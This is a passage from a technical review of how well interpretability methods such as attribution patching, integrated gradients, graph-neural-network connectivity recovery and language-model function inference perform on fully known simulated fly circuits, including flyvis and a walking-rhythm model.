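The constant current looks more important when signals are replaced with zero. The ranking reverses when they are replaced with their held-out means, because the constant current is always 5, and replacing 5 with 5 changes nothing. As in the three-unit network, both results are correct, because the two replacements measure different things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that replacing a signal with its mean removes only what varies across inputs and keeps what is constant.

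Same-stimulus replacement fails as a test because it preserves information it is meant to remove. The varying current is 2 on this clip, and its replacement is also 2. In flyvis, currents rise and fall as the bars pass, so replacing them with their average removes some information about timing. But the average differs from clip to clip, so the altered model still receives information about the stimulus through a connection that is supposed to be gone. Dhawan calls this leakage and uses held-out means as the main replacement instead.

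Leakage does moderate damage when only one connection is removed. On average, the same-stimulus and held-out answer keys shared about 16 of their top 20 classes, and the rank correlation between their effects was 0.785 for the strong readout and 0.699 for the weak one. Leakage does much more damage when hundreds of connections are replaced together.

The top 20 classes also differ among the other replacements. On average, only 6.6 classes were in the top 20 under all three of zero, held-out-mean and counterfactual replacement for the strong readout, and only 5.3 for the weak readout. A claim that a connection is among the 20 most important in flyvis is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

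Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why zero is often a poor replacement value. Replacing a signal deletes its information, but it can also disrupt the rest of the network by supplying a value that is associated with a different input or never occurs in normal use. To reduce this disruption, they search for the constant that harms the model's performance least. On the name task, the loss under this optimal constant was only 11% of the loss under zero ablation for the median component of GPT-2, so most of the zero-ablation loss came from disruption rather than missing information. Mueller and colleagues also include optimal constants in their benchmark, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. Dhawan did not test optimal constants on flyvis.

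The test grating moves at 0 degrees and the held-out gratings at 90, 180 and 270, so the held-out mean includes the opposite direction but not the test direction. If a connection carries a current of 4 at 0 degrees, 2 at right angles and 0 at 180 degrees, its held-out mean is (2 + 0 + 2)/3, or about 1.3, whereas the mean over all four directions is 2. Replacing the current with its held-out mean therefore somewhat exaggerates what the connection contributes. The held-out clips also contain only gratings, so a current that is constant across them might vary a good deal in natural scenes.

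### Two ways to estimate an effect

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching, the first of the two methods. An edge is a connection between two components. The method applies the same gradient-based estimate as in the three-unit network to the signal on each edge, multiplying slope by change.

In flyvis, each connection class has a strength *w*, and setting it to zero is a change of −*w*. The estimated loss of output is therefore:

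estimated loss = *w* × (slope of the output with respect to *w*)

This estimate assumes that nothing replaces the lost current. For the other replacements, Dhawan subtracts the output that the replacement current *r* should restore:

estimated loss = *w* × (slope with respect to *w*) − *r* × (slope with respect to the receiving cell's input)

The second term is summed over all receiving cells and times. In the example with two currents, every slope is 1. The zero version gives estimated losses of 5 and 2. The held-out version gives 5 − 5 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2, which are the true losses under held-out replacement. An estimate is "matched" when it uses the same replacement as the measurement. Once the replacement currents are known, a matched estimate takes no more computation than a mismatched one.

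The second method, integrated gradients, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan's *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). To get the average slope it uses, Dhawan scaled all 604 strengths together from zero to their trained values, took the slope at 20 points along the way, and computed for each class:

attribution = *w* × (average slope with respect to *w* along the path)

For matched versions, the replacement currents fade out as the strengths rise, and each class's attribution includes the effect of its own replacement current. The attributions should add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the path, a property known as completeness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the general formula and this property.

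Completeness is useful for dividing an output among components, but it can conflict with the effects of removing components one at a time. Suppose an output of 10 comes from two routes. One is a chain of three connections that delivers 6, and the other is a single direct connection that delivers 4:

output = 6 × *w*₁ × *w*₂ × *w*₃ + 4 × *w*₄, with every *w* equal to 1

Removing any link in the chain lowers the output by 6, and removing the direct connection lowers it by 4. Edge attribution patching gets all four right, because the slopes are 6, 6, 6 and 4. Integrated gradients averages the slopes as all the strengths are scaled together, which gives 2 for each link in the chain and 4 for the direct connection. These attributions add up to the output of 10, but they rank the direct connection first. The true losses add up to 22, so no method that divides up an output of 10 could reproduce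 them.

Signals in flyvis pass through several cell types between the eye and T4 and T5, so this conflict probably affects many of its connections. Dhawan notes that integrated gradients uses one path rather than a separate path for each of the 604 connections, while the answer key contains the effects of individual connections.

### How well the estimates matched

Dhawan scored the estimates in three ways. **Rank correlation** (Spearman's) compares the order of all 604 estimates with the order of the measured effects. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. For *n* items whose ranks differ by *d*, without ties, it is:

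rank correlation = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

If a method ranks four connections correctly except that it swaps the last two, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

**AUROC** measures only how well a method separates the 20 classes with the largest effects from the other 584. It is the probability that a randomly chosen class from the true top 20 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen class from the rest, so 0.5 is chance. **Precision at 20** is the share of the method's top 20 that belongs to the true top 20. Random guessing would average 20/604, or about 0.03.

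| Method | Estimate assumes | Measured with | Rank correlation, strong readout | Rank correlation, weak readout | AUROC | Precision at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| Edge attribution patching | zero | held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| Edge attribution patching | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
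| Edge attribution patching | zero | counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| Edge attribution patching | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| Integrated gradients | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
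| Integrated gradients | zero | counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| Integrated gradients | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |

Across both readouts, edge attribution patching had an average rank correlation of 0.872 with the held-out effects when it was matched to them and 0.126 when it assumed zero replacement. The gap remained when Dhawan kept only connections with large effects, with correlations of 0.783 and 0.132, so the unreliable order of tiny effects can't explain it.

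The low figure shows how the method can be misused, not that it is flawed. Syed and colleagues' original formula includes the replacement value, so applying it as written gives a matched estimate. An evaluator who computed scores for zero ablation and then treated them as the effects of some other change could wrongly conclude that attribution doesn't work on flyvis.

The mismatch hardly lowers AUROC, which was 0.970 for the matched estimates and 0.933 for the mismatched ones. The zero-based estimates did no better (0.927) against zero ablation, the replacement they assume. A connection that carries a lot of information about the stimulus often carries a large current too, which may be why it ranks near the top under either estimate. The choice of replacement therefore matters less to a researcher who only wants a list of candidates to examine than to one who wants to know the size of each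 effect.

At an AUROC of 0.970, a class from the true top 20 outranks, on average, 97% of the other 584 classes, so about 18 of them rank above it. The best method in the table can therefore have this AUROC even though only about 13 of the 20 classes it ranks highest are in the true top 20.

Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution as a filter and then measuring the highest-ranked components directly. This catches components that the method overrates, but not those it ranks too low to be measured. Nobody can count these misses in most networks, but exhaustive interventions make it possible in flyvis. The true top 20s across ten models and two readouts contain 400 entries. With held-out means, matched edge attribution patching ranked 72 of them (18%) outside its top 40, and integrated gradients missed 127 (32%).

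Integrated gradients had the lower rank correlation in every matched comparison, which is surprising for a method meant to correct errors in a single slope. Numerical error is unlikely to be the main cause, since under held-out replacement the attributions typically added up to the right total within about 0.6% of the clean output. The way the method divides credit along chains is a more likely cause. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave each attention head in a language model its own path, and integrated gradients was more accurate than a single slope in all nine comparisons. The flyvis results are therefore evidence against scaling all connections together to predict single removals, but not against integrated gradients in general.

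Dhawan wrote several predictions into the analysis scripts before running them. One was that AUROC would be 0.75 or lower for the weak readout in at least six of the ten models, but the average AUROC was about 0.94. Another was that the methods would tend to miss inhibitory connections. This was plausible because if inhibition holds a cell's voltage well below zero, a tiny change in the inhibition doesn't affect the cell's output, so the slope is zero, even though removing the inhibition completely might activate the cell.

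With the leaky same-stimulus answer key and zero-based estimates, the prediction seemed to be right. Inhibitory connections made up 63% of the top-20 connections that edge attribution patching missed and 56% of those that integrated gradients missed, compared with about 48% of the top 20 as a whole. With the answer key based on held-out means and matched estimates, the figures were 50% and 44%, close to the 43% to 46% in the top 20 as a whole. The methods' apparent tendency to miss inhibitory connections therefore came largely from the scoring.

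### The same comparison in language models

All of these scores come from ten versions of one architecture, chosen because they had the best task scores in the released files. Results on other networks have been very uneven.

In an early test, Syed and colleagues compared the effects estimated by edge attribution patching with measured effects in a small language model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and were about twice as large. Across three tasks overall, edge attribution patching was still better at recovering previously identified circuits than a method that measures effects directly. A method can therefore predict individual effects poorly and still be useful for finding circuits, at least when judged against circuits that people found by hand.

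In models with up to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons why attribution underrates important components. The first is saturation, which occurs because attention heads use a function that flattens near 0 and 1, so its slope there is almost zero even when a large change would have a large effect. The second is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. They reduced the first problem by recomputing the attention step exactly, and the second by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time.

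Agreement can vary widely even on a single task. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared estimates with measurements on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task. With ordinary slopes, the correlation for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large was 0.006. Replacing the slopes with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation raised it to 0.956 with about the same amount of computation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network under special rules for each type of layer.

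Zhang and Wang looked at the five components with the largest measured effects in each of 14 combinations of model and task. Attribution's average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of the true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by measured effect but 27th by attribution. They traced most of the error to the network's response downstream. To correct for it, they also calculated how the slope changes along the direction of the replacement, which moved the head up to 12th.

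Errors also tend to concentrate in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues measured 256 neurons per layer exactly, some of them chosen to be representative, and shifted the remaining estimates by the typical error in that sample. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time measuring the highest-ranked neurons. It also helped in a 32-billion-parameter model.

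The accuracy of attribution can also differ between two networks built for the same purpose. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from images and written instructions, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. In GR00T N1.7, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.972. In π0.5, attribution predicted the largest positive effect for changes to direction words or similar cues, but the measured effect was negative.

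These studies use different measures of agreement, so their figures can't be compared directly with flyvis's 0.872. They show that a method's good score in one network is only weak evidence that it will score well in another. flyvis may also be an easy case. The only nonlinearity in its equation for a cell's voltage is the cut-off at zero, and it has none of the attention functions that cause saturation in transformers. On the other hand, its signals travel around loops, which a transformer's do not within a single pass.

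### Keeping only the top-ranked connections

Dhawan tested whether the top-ranked connections form a circuit by checking whether they could reproduce the model's behaviour on eight clips, which showed forward-moving and backward-drifting gratings in four directions. A reduced model reproduced a clip if its estimate of the direction was within 45 degrees of the full model's, its estimated motion was between half and twice as strong, and its overall activity stayed within bounds. The target was to reproduce six of the eight clips.

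With all other connections set to zero, reaching the target took at least half of the network in a typical model:

| Connections ranked by | Median number needed, out of 604 | Range across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Measured single effects | 320 | 160–604 |
| Integrated gradients | 320 | 80–604 |
| Edge attribution patching | 604 | 320–604 |

The first row is the most informative because its ranking comes from the exhaustive interventions themselves, so even a method with a perfect score in the previous test would still need 320 connections. Edge attribution patching predicted single effects under zero ablation better than integrated gradients did, but its rankings were worse for this purpose.

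Redundancy is one possible reason. Two connections that duplicate each other both rank at the bottom, so keeping only the top-ranked connections removes both and loses their signal. Setting hundreds of inputs to zero may also push the remaining cells far from their normal activity. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that, in language models, accurate estimates of single effects do not guarantee a circuit that works as a whole.

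Dhawan also tried building sets directly by adding, at each step, the connection that most improved the score on the eight clips. Under zero ablation, this search did not reach the target within 60 connections in any of the ten models. This result doesn't rule out a smaller set, since a step-by-step search can miss connections that help only in combination.

Dhawan found much smaller sets with looser tests. One test required a set to keep more than 80% of the output on a single clip, and sets of two to eight connections passed. But this test had no upper limit on the output, and removing most of the network sometimes made the output more than a thousand times larger than normal. The same sets reproduced the output on at most two of the eight clips.

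Replacing the removed connections with their same-stimulus means also produced small sets. The search reached six of the eight clips in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. In 13 of those 16 sets, no path led from any photoreceptor to the decoder, so the network could not respond to what the eye received. The information about the stimulus must have come from the replacement currents, which the full model had produced while processing the same clip.

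## Recovering hidden wiring and function from activity

Dhawan's tests used a fully known network to find which of its connections mattered. A researcher can also hide part of a known network, such as its connection strengths, give a method the rest, and score how accurately it recovers the hidden part. Simulations suit this kind of test because the researcher knows the hidden values.

The difficulty of recovering wiring from activity depends on how much information the method is given. Estimating connection strengths when the wiring diagram is known is much easier than inferring from activity alone which neurons are connected.

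### Why correlated neurons may not be connected

Suppose neuron C excites neuron A after one time step and neuron B after two, and there is no synapse between A and B. If C is active at times 1, 4 and 5, the three neurons behave like this:

| Time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B always repeats what A did one step earlier. A researcher who recorded only A and B would conclude that A excites B, and a Granger causality test would support this conclusion, because A's past predicts B perfectly.

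Recording C as well doesn't show which explanation is right, because "C excites B after two steps" and "A excites B after one step" both fit every entry. Suppose a random fluctuation makes A active at time 4, without any input from C. If A excited B, B would be active at time 5. B stays inactive, so the second explanation is wrong. Researchers can wait for such a fluctuation or stimulate A themselves.

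*Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (Simeon, 2026) found the same effect in simulated networks of 12 neurons. When every neuron was recorded and none was stimulated, the error in the estimated connections was above 4, compared with 0.54 expected by chance. Moderate random stimulation cut the error to about 0.03.

Networks extracted from models that predict neural activity can also link neurons that share inputs but are not connected. *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* (2025) compared such networks with the known wiring of simulated circuits. The networks strongly matched the pattern of which neurons share inputs, but agreed only modestly with the actual directed connections.

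### A graph neural network trained on flyvis

Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld, in *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, tried to recover the parameters of a flyvis model from its activity. They simulated the central 217 of its 721 columns, which contain 13,741 neurons and about 434,000 connections, while the model watched videos. They then trained a graph neural network, a network that passes messages between units along a given set of connections, to predict how fast each neuron's voltage was changing:

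predicted rate of change of *vᵢ* = *f*(*vᵢ*, *aᵢ*, Σ*ⱼ* *Ŵᵢⱼ* *g*(*vⱼ*, *aⱼ*)², *stimulusᵢ*)

The function *g* turns sending neuron *j*'s voltage into a message, and squaring keeps the message from being negative. *Ŵ* is the estimated weight of the connection. The function *f* combines the sum of the weighted messages with the receiving neuron's own voltage and stimulus. All neurons share *f* and *g*, which are small neural networks. The code *aᵢ*, two numbers in most runs, lets different kinds of neuron behave differently. Training adjusts *f*, *g*, the weights and the codes together.

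During training, the method receives the stimulus, the voltage of every neuron, and the candidate wiring, which is a list of which neurons connect to which. This list rules out 99.8% of the about 189 million ordered pairs among the 13,741 neurons. The method still has to find the sign and strength of each connection. It does so without information about cell types or the fact that all connections in a class share one strength factor, so it estimates each of the 434,000 weights separately.

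Allier and colleagues read the time constants and resting potentials off the learned function *f*. In flyvis, if a neuron has a time constant of 50 milliseconds and a resting potential of 0.5 and receives no input, its voltage *v* changes at a rate of (0.5 − *v*)/50 per millisecond. The rate is 0.01 when *v* is 0 and −0.01 when *v* is 1. A line through these points crosses zero at the resting potential, 0.5, and its slope of −1/50 gives the time constant.

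The weights need a correction first. A weight of 0.4 with a message of 1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.2 with a message of 2, so training can settle on either. In *GNN Results*, Allier and colleagues describe how they use the slopes of the learned functions to remove this ambiguity. They then compare the recovered values with the true ones, where an *R*² of 1 is a perfect match:

| Recovered quantity | No noise | Low noise | High noise |
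|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Time constants | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Resting potentials | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The study's overview gives 0.98 instead of 0.79 for resting potentials at high noise. It also reports that, at that noise level, grouping neurons by what the method had learned about them recovered their cell types with 91% accuracy.

Allier and colleagues added the noise as a separate random input to each neuron. It probably helps for the same reason as the stray fluctuation in the three-neuron example. Without it, neurons that respond to the same part of a video rise and fall together, and their separate effects are hard to distinguish. Resting potentials may be the hardest to recover because a neuron with a resting potential of 0.5 and a steady input of 0.2 behaves exactly like one with a resting potential of 0.7 and no input.

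The best scores come from training at high noise, which is an unusually favourable condition. In *GNN Testing*, Allier and colleagues ran the trained networks forward on 15 sets of videos not used in training. The forecasts of the network trained at high noise correlated at 0.98 with noise-free activity, but at only 0.17 with activity at its training noise level. Most of each neuron's activity at that level must therefore have been independent random fluctuation. Real neurons are noisy too, but neighbouring cells may share much of their noise, and shared noise would help less.

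### Removing half the connections

The network trained without noise made the best forecasts of noise-free activity, yet it had the worst estimates of the parameters. An intervention exposed the problem. Allier and colleagues deleted a random half of the connections from the simulation, deleted the same connections from each trained network, and compared the two without any retraining. The table shows the average correlation between forecast and simulated activity on noise-free test runs:

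| Activity used in training | All connections present | Half the connections removed |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.997 | 0.932 |
| Low noise | 0.991 | 0.945 |
| High noise | 0.984 | 0.971 |

The ranking reverses because a network with wrong parameters can predict the intact circuit almost perfectly when its errors cancel out, but removing connections stops them from cancelling. This is the study's most useful result for anyone testing explanations, because it shows that accurate prediction of ordinary activity is poor evidence for a mechanism and that interventions provide better evidence.

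It still tests the circuit as a whole. The method was given information on which connections had been removed, and the score pools the effects of more than 200,000 removals. Dhawan's measurements of single connection classes would provide more detailed ground truth for the same trained networks.

### Imperfect maps and recordings

Real connectomes contain errors, and real recordings don't measure voltage exactly. Allier and colleagues tested the effect of both at the low noise level. In *Robustness to Edge Removal*, they omitted 2% to 20% of the true connections from the list given to the method. In *Robustness to Extra Null Edges*, they added up to four false connections for every true one. In *Robustness to Measurement Noise*, they added random errors to the voltages given to the method, without changing the simulated activity.

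| Change | Weights | Time constants | Resting potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 2–20% of true connections missing | 0.80–0.87 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.01–0.33 |
| 100–400% false connections added | 0.94–0.98 | 0.41–0.99 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Measurement errors, smallest to largest | 0.96 to 0.76 | 0.98 to 0.85 | 0.46 to 0.01 |

False connections only slightly reduced the accuracy of the estimated weights, since the method can set the weight of a false connection close to zero. Even with 400% added, though, the list of connections still ruled out almost 99% of all possible pairs. Allier and colleagues describe the overall degradation as modest, which is fair for the weights but not for the resting potentials, since the method barely recovered them.

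Missing connections did more damage. Leaving out only 2% lowered the score for the remaining weights from 0.99 to 0.87, probably because the method adjusted them to account for signals carried by the missing connections, which it had no way to restore. The test also removed connections at random, whereas the losses in real maps are concentrated on thin twigs that nobody has attached to a cell, so some kinds of connection may be missing far more often than others.

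Measurement errors are a particular problem because the method learns from rates of change. If frames are 20 milliseconds apart, an error of 0.1 in one voltage becomes an error of 0.1/0.02 = 5 per second in the rate. At the highest level of measurement error tested, the recovered weights were typically about half their true size.

In *GNN + INR*, Allier and colleagues also hid the video and trained another network to reconstruct it along with the circuit. The reconstruction reached an *R*² of 0.67 after they rescaled it to fit the real video. They had to rescale it because a stimulus twice as strong would produce the same voltages if the neurons were half as sensitive to it.

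All of these scores benefit from tuning that used the true parameters, which would be unknown in a real animal. *GNN Training* acknowledges that many combinations of parameters predict the voltages equally well. To favour the right ones, Allier and colleagues penalise complicated functions and require *g* to rise with voltage. They set the strength of these and other constraints with the help of an AI coding agent, whose targets included accurate recovery of the true parameters. In the second-mildest measurement-error test, tuning raised the score for the weights from about 0.82 to 0.93. A researcher working with real recordings would have to hope that settings chosen on a simulation still worked.

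An earlier version of the method didn't need a wiring diagram. In *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) simulated random networks and recovered the connections from activity alone, including all 64 million weights in a network of 8,000 neurons. But the test was easier in other ways. Every neuron was recorded, and most of the networks were densely connected, whereas the flyvis simulation has only 0.2% of possible connections. The researchers list what they would have to add for real data, including delays, diffusing chemical signals, connections that change over time, and the indirect way recordings reflect activity.

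### When some neurons are not recorded

Every test of the graph neural network on flyvis used the activity of all 13,741 neurons. Recordings from animals usually miss some neurons, and any of these could have the same role as C. Kinger and colleagues had data on 189 identified head neurons in the worm, but they note that their estimated connections still mix direct effects with effects that pass through unrecorded cells.

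Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, offer a way around this that uses only the fastest fluctuations. A neuron smooths its input, so fast fluctuations weaken at every synapse they cross. In one common model, the response falls with frequency to the power 1.5. Quadrupling the frequency then weakens the effect of a direct connection by a factor of 4^1.5 = 8, and the effect of a path through two synapses by 8 × 8 = 64. A hidden neuron that drives both A and B also links them through two synapses, so its contribution shrinks by 64 as well. At high enough frequencies, what remains is mostly direct:

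correlation of A and B ≈ (effect of B on A) × (B's own fluctuations) + (effect of A on B) × (A's own fluctuations)

The two terms can be separated because an effect always comes after its cause.

Wakhloo and Mizera simulated 1,000 spiking neurons and inferred connection strengths from recordings of only 200 of them over 5.6 hours of simulated time. The correlation between true and recovered strengths was 0.86 for excitatory neurons and 0.99 for inhibitory ones. Inhibitory synapses were about four times as strong in the simulation, which probably made them easier to detect.

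The method needs long recordings with very precise timing, and calcium sensors are too slow for that. Its argument that shared input fades relies on spikes, which flyvis neurons don't produce. The method also assumes that the network is in a steady state without large synchronised events. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) likewise notes that activity between network-wide bursts reveals wiring more reliably, and cautions against substituting connections inferred from activity for measured wiring.

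*Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (Yoon, 2025) instead adds extra units to a graph neural network to stand for the unrecorded neurons. The method interpolates the starting activity of these units from recorded neighbours, so the researcher needs to know roughly where the unrecorded neurons belong. Their positions are simple to identify in Yoon's test case, a ring of 100 neurons similar to the fly's heading circuit but with several peaks of activity at once. Neurons in different peaks are active together without being connected, which causes standard methods to infer connections that don't exist. With all neurons recorded, Yoon's error was 0.061, compared with 0.244 for a widely used statistical model. Yoon reports that the advantage persisted when some neurons were unrecorded.

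### Inferring function from wiring with a language model

A researcher can also hide what a cell type does. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, gave a language model the fly's wiring and asked it to infer the functions of about 9,000 cell types.

They first had language models search the literature and summarise the experimental findings on each type. Together with summaries written by experts, this gave 488 types of known function as test cases. For each type, the prompt listed its direct inputs and outputs, with their signs and strengths, and its indirect links to sensory neurons and to other types of known function. The strength of an indirect link is the product of the strengths of its steps, each measured as a share of the receiving cell's total input. The prompt also described the functions of the connected types, but left out anything known about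 the type in question.

Yin and Cardona scored the answers with a second model that converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Inferred descriptions were more similar to the published description of the same type than to those of other types, by a median of 0.088 on a scale where identical texts score 1. For comparison, the gap was 0.125 when people and a language model each summarised the literature on the same type.

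These differences are statistically clear but hard to interpret. In one test with most of the information removed, the model described CB0499, a neuron that helps trigger feeding, as a "left-preferring decision gate" and didn't mention taste or feeding. This answer still scored 0.40, while a largely correct description of T4a, the T4 subtype that prefers front-to-back motion, scored only 0.55. Yin and Cardona acknowledge that they haven't systematically checked whether high similarity means two descriptions agree about function.

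The published answers could also have been in the model's training data, and Yin and Cardona checked for this in three ways:

- **Keeping only the name.** They removed the descriptions of known functions and replaced every name except that of the cell type in question. Scores fell for 77% of types, so the name and wiring were usually not enough. The good answer for T4a came from this test, however, which suggests that the model does remember well-studied cells.
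- **Removing all names.** They replaced every name but kept the descriptions of the connected types. Scores stayed close to those for the full prompt, so the model didn't depend on names.
- **Using a later discovery.** The model came out in April 2026. In June, experimenters reported that a visual cell type called LoVPN responds more strongly to light when a fly has lost its antennae, and that another type, LHPV6m1, carries antennal signals to it. Silencing LHPV6m1 also improved visual learning. The language model had already inferred that LoVPN responds to visual objects mainly when other senses are quiet and helps the fly learn about them, and had named LHPV6m1 as one of the inhibitory inputs responsible.

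The second check is weaker than it looks, because a model given a description of a cell whose inputs detect brightening at neighbouring points may identify it as T4 without seeing its name. Connected neurons also often have related functions, so a program that copied the description of a cell's strongest partner might score better than chance. The third check is much more convincing because it rules out recall, but it is only one case, and Yin and Cardona judged it themselves.

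Yin and Cardona then asked the model for the functions of six larger circuits, one of which contained 1,047 cell types, but did not score the answers. For all six, the first behavioural context listed involved hunger, foraging or food. This may reflect the circuits they chose, the literature, or a tendency of the model to give this kind of answer for any fly circuit.

### From recovered parameters to an explanation

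The flyvis equation is a special case of the graph neural network's equation, so some setting of *f*, *g* and the weights reproduces the simulation exactly. There is no such guarantee for a real fly. In Groschner and colleagues' account of T4, for example, inhibition divides the excitation, so the result depends on the amount of each. The graph neural network adds all incoming messages into one total before *f* acts on it, so it can't represent this division exactly. It also has no route for the peptide signals that cross the worm's nervous system without synapses. High scores on flyvis therefore show that the method can find the right parameters when its assumptions hold, but not what it would find when those assumptions fail, and a researcher looking only at its predictions might not notice the failure.

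Even perfect recovery would produce only a copy of flyvis, whose parameters were already public. Researchers would still have to explain how it detects motion, just as someone with every weight of the XOR network still has to choose between the "or" and adding descriptions. Researchers can read an artificial network's weights directly, so interpreting one doesn't require recovering them from activity.

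Yin and Cardona's test is closer to what interpretability methods attempt because the hidden answer is a function. However, they score answers by text similarity, which is a weak measure. In their prompts for whole circuits, they also ask the model to predict the effect of silencing or activating a particular cell, and to state which result would prove it wrong. Researchers could test those predictions in a simulation, such as Shiu and colleagues' whole-brain model, and then in flies.

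## Finding the smallest circuit that suffices

When Dhawan kept only the flyvis connection classes with the largest individual effects, a typical model still needed about half of its classes to work. Finding a smaller circuit means testing components in combination. Researchers have done this with flyvis and with a simulation of the fly's nerve cord that produces a walking rhythm.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

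A set of components is sufficient for a behaviour if the network still produces the behaviour when everything outside the set is removed. A component is necessary if removing it alone stops the behaviour. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its members leaves a set that is no longer sufficient. A network can have one minimal set of three neurons and another of five, so a minimal set is not always the smallest.

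Suppose a motor neuron fires whenever neuron A or neuron B is active, and normally both are. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so ranking neurons by the effect of removing each one puts A and B at the bottom, even though the motor neuron stops firing if both are removed. Neither neuron is necessary, and each is a minimal sufficient set on its own.

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, measure this kind of dependence by comparing the damage from four versions of the network:

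interaction = damage(neither removed) + damage(both removed) − damage(A removed) − damage(B removed)

If damage runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the behaviour is lost), the measure separates three cases:

| Relation between A and B | Neither removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stand in for the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 |
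| Each is necessary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Their effects add up | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 |

Single-neuron rankings fail when the interaction is strongly positive but work well when it is strongly negative, because removing a neuron alone then clearly shows its importance.

A neuron can be necessary in the full network but absent from a smaller circuit that works. This is possible because removing other neurons can help, for example by taking away inhibition. If removal could only do harm, every necessary neuron would belong to every sufficient set.

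### A three-neuron circuit for walking

Many animals can walk without rhythmic commands from the brain, because circuits in the spinal cord or nerve cord turn a steady signal into a rhythm. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) searched for such a circuit in the fly. The study appeared in *Nature* in October 2026, with the word "circuit" dropped from the title.

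The preprint describes a simulation of 4,604 neurons that control the front legs, taken from a connectome of a male fly's nerve cord. These neurons include 144 leg motor neurons and 1,318 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain. Synapse counts set the relative strengths of the connections. Each neuron also has a gain, a threshold, a maximum firing rate and a time constant, none of which the connectome contains. Pugliese and colleagues drew these 18,416 values at random from plausible ranges instead of fitting them, and repeated each simulation with many draws.

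They scored rhythm by comparing each active motor neuron's activity with time-shifted copies of itself, so that 0 means no repeating pattern and 1 means a perfectly regular one. They then gave a steady input to each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn. Only 37 produced an average score above 0.5. The highest scores came from the left and right cells of the type DNg100, which was already known to make flies walk.

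To find out which neurons turn DNg100's steady signal into a rhythm, they pruned the network:

1. Delete every neuron that is inactive while DNg100 is stimulated.
2. Silence one of the remaining interneurons, choosing weakly active ones more often.
3. Run the simulation again. If the rhythm score is still at least 0.5, delete the neuron for good. If not, restore it.
4. Repeat until silencing any remaining neuron would bring the score below 0.5.

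Of 1,024 pruning runs, each with its own random draw of neuron properties, 636 ended with the same three interneurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). DNg100 excites E1, E1 excites E2, and E2 excites I1. After this delay, I1 inhibits both E1 and E2, which cuts off its own input. The inhibition then fades, E1 responds to DNg100 again, and the cycle repeats. No neuron in the model can produce bursts of activity by itself, so the rhythm comes from the connections.

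The three-neuron circuit kept the rhythm, but a stronger input to DNg100 did not change its frequency. In the full network, a stronger input made the motor neurons oscillate faster. Pugliese and colleagues confirmed this prediction in headless flies, whose legs stepped faster when stronger light activated DNg100. The pruning criterion required only a rhythm, so the procedure could remove whatever controls its speed.

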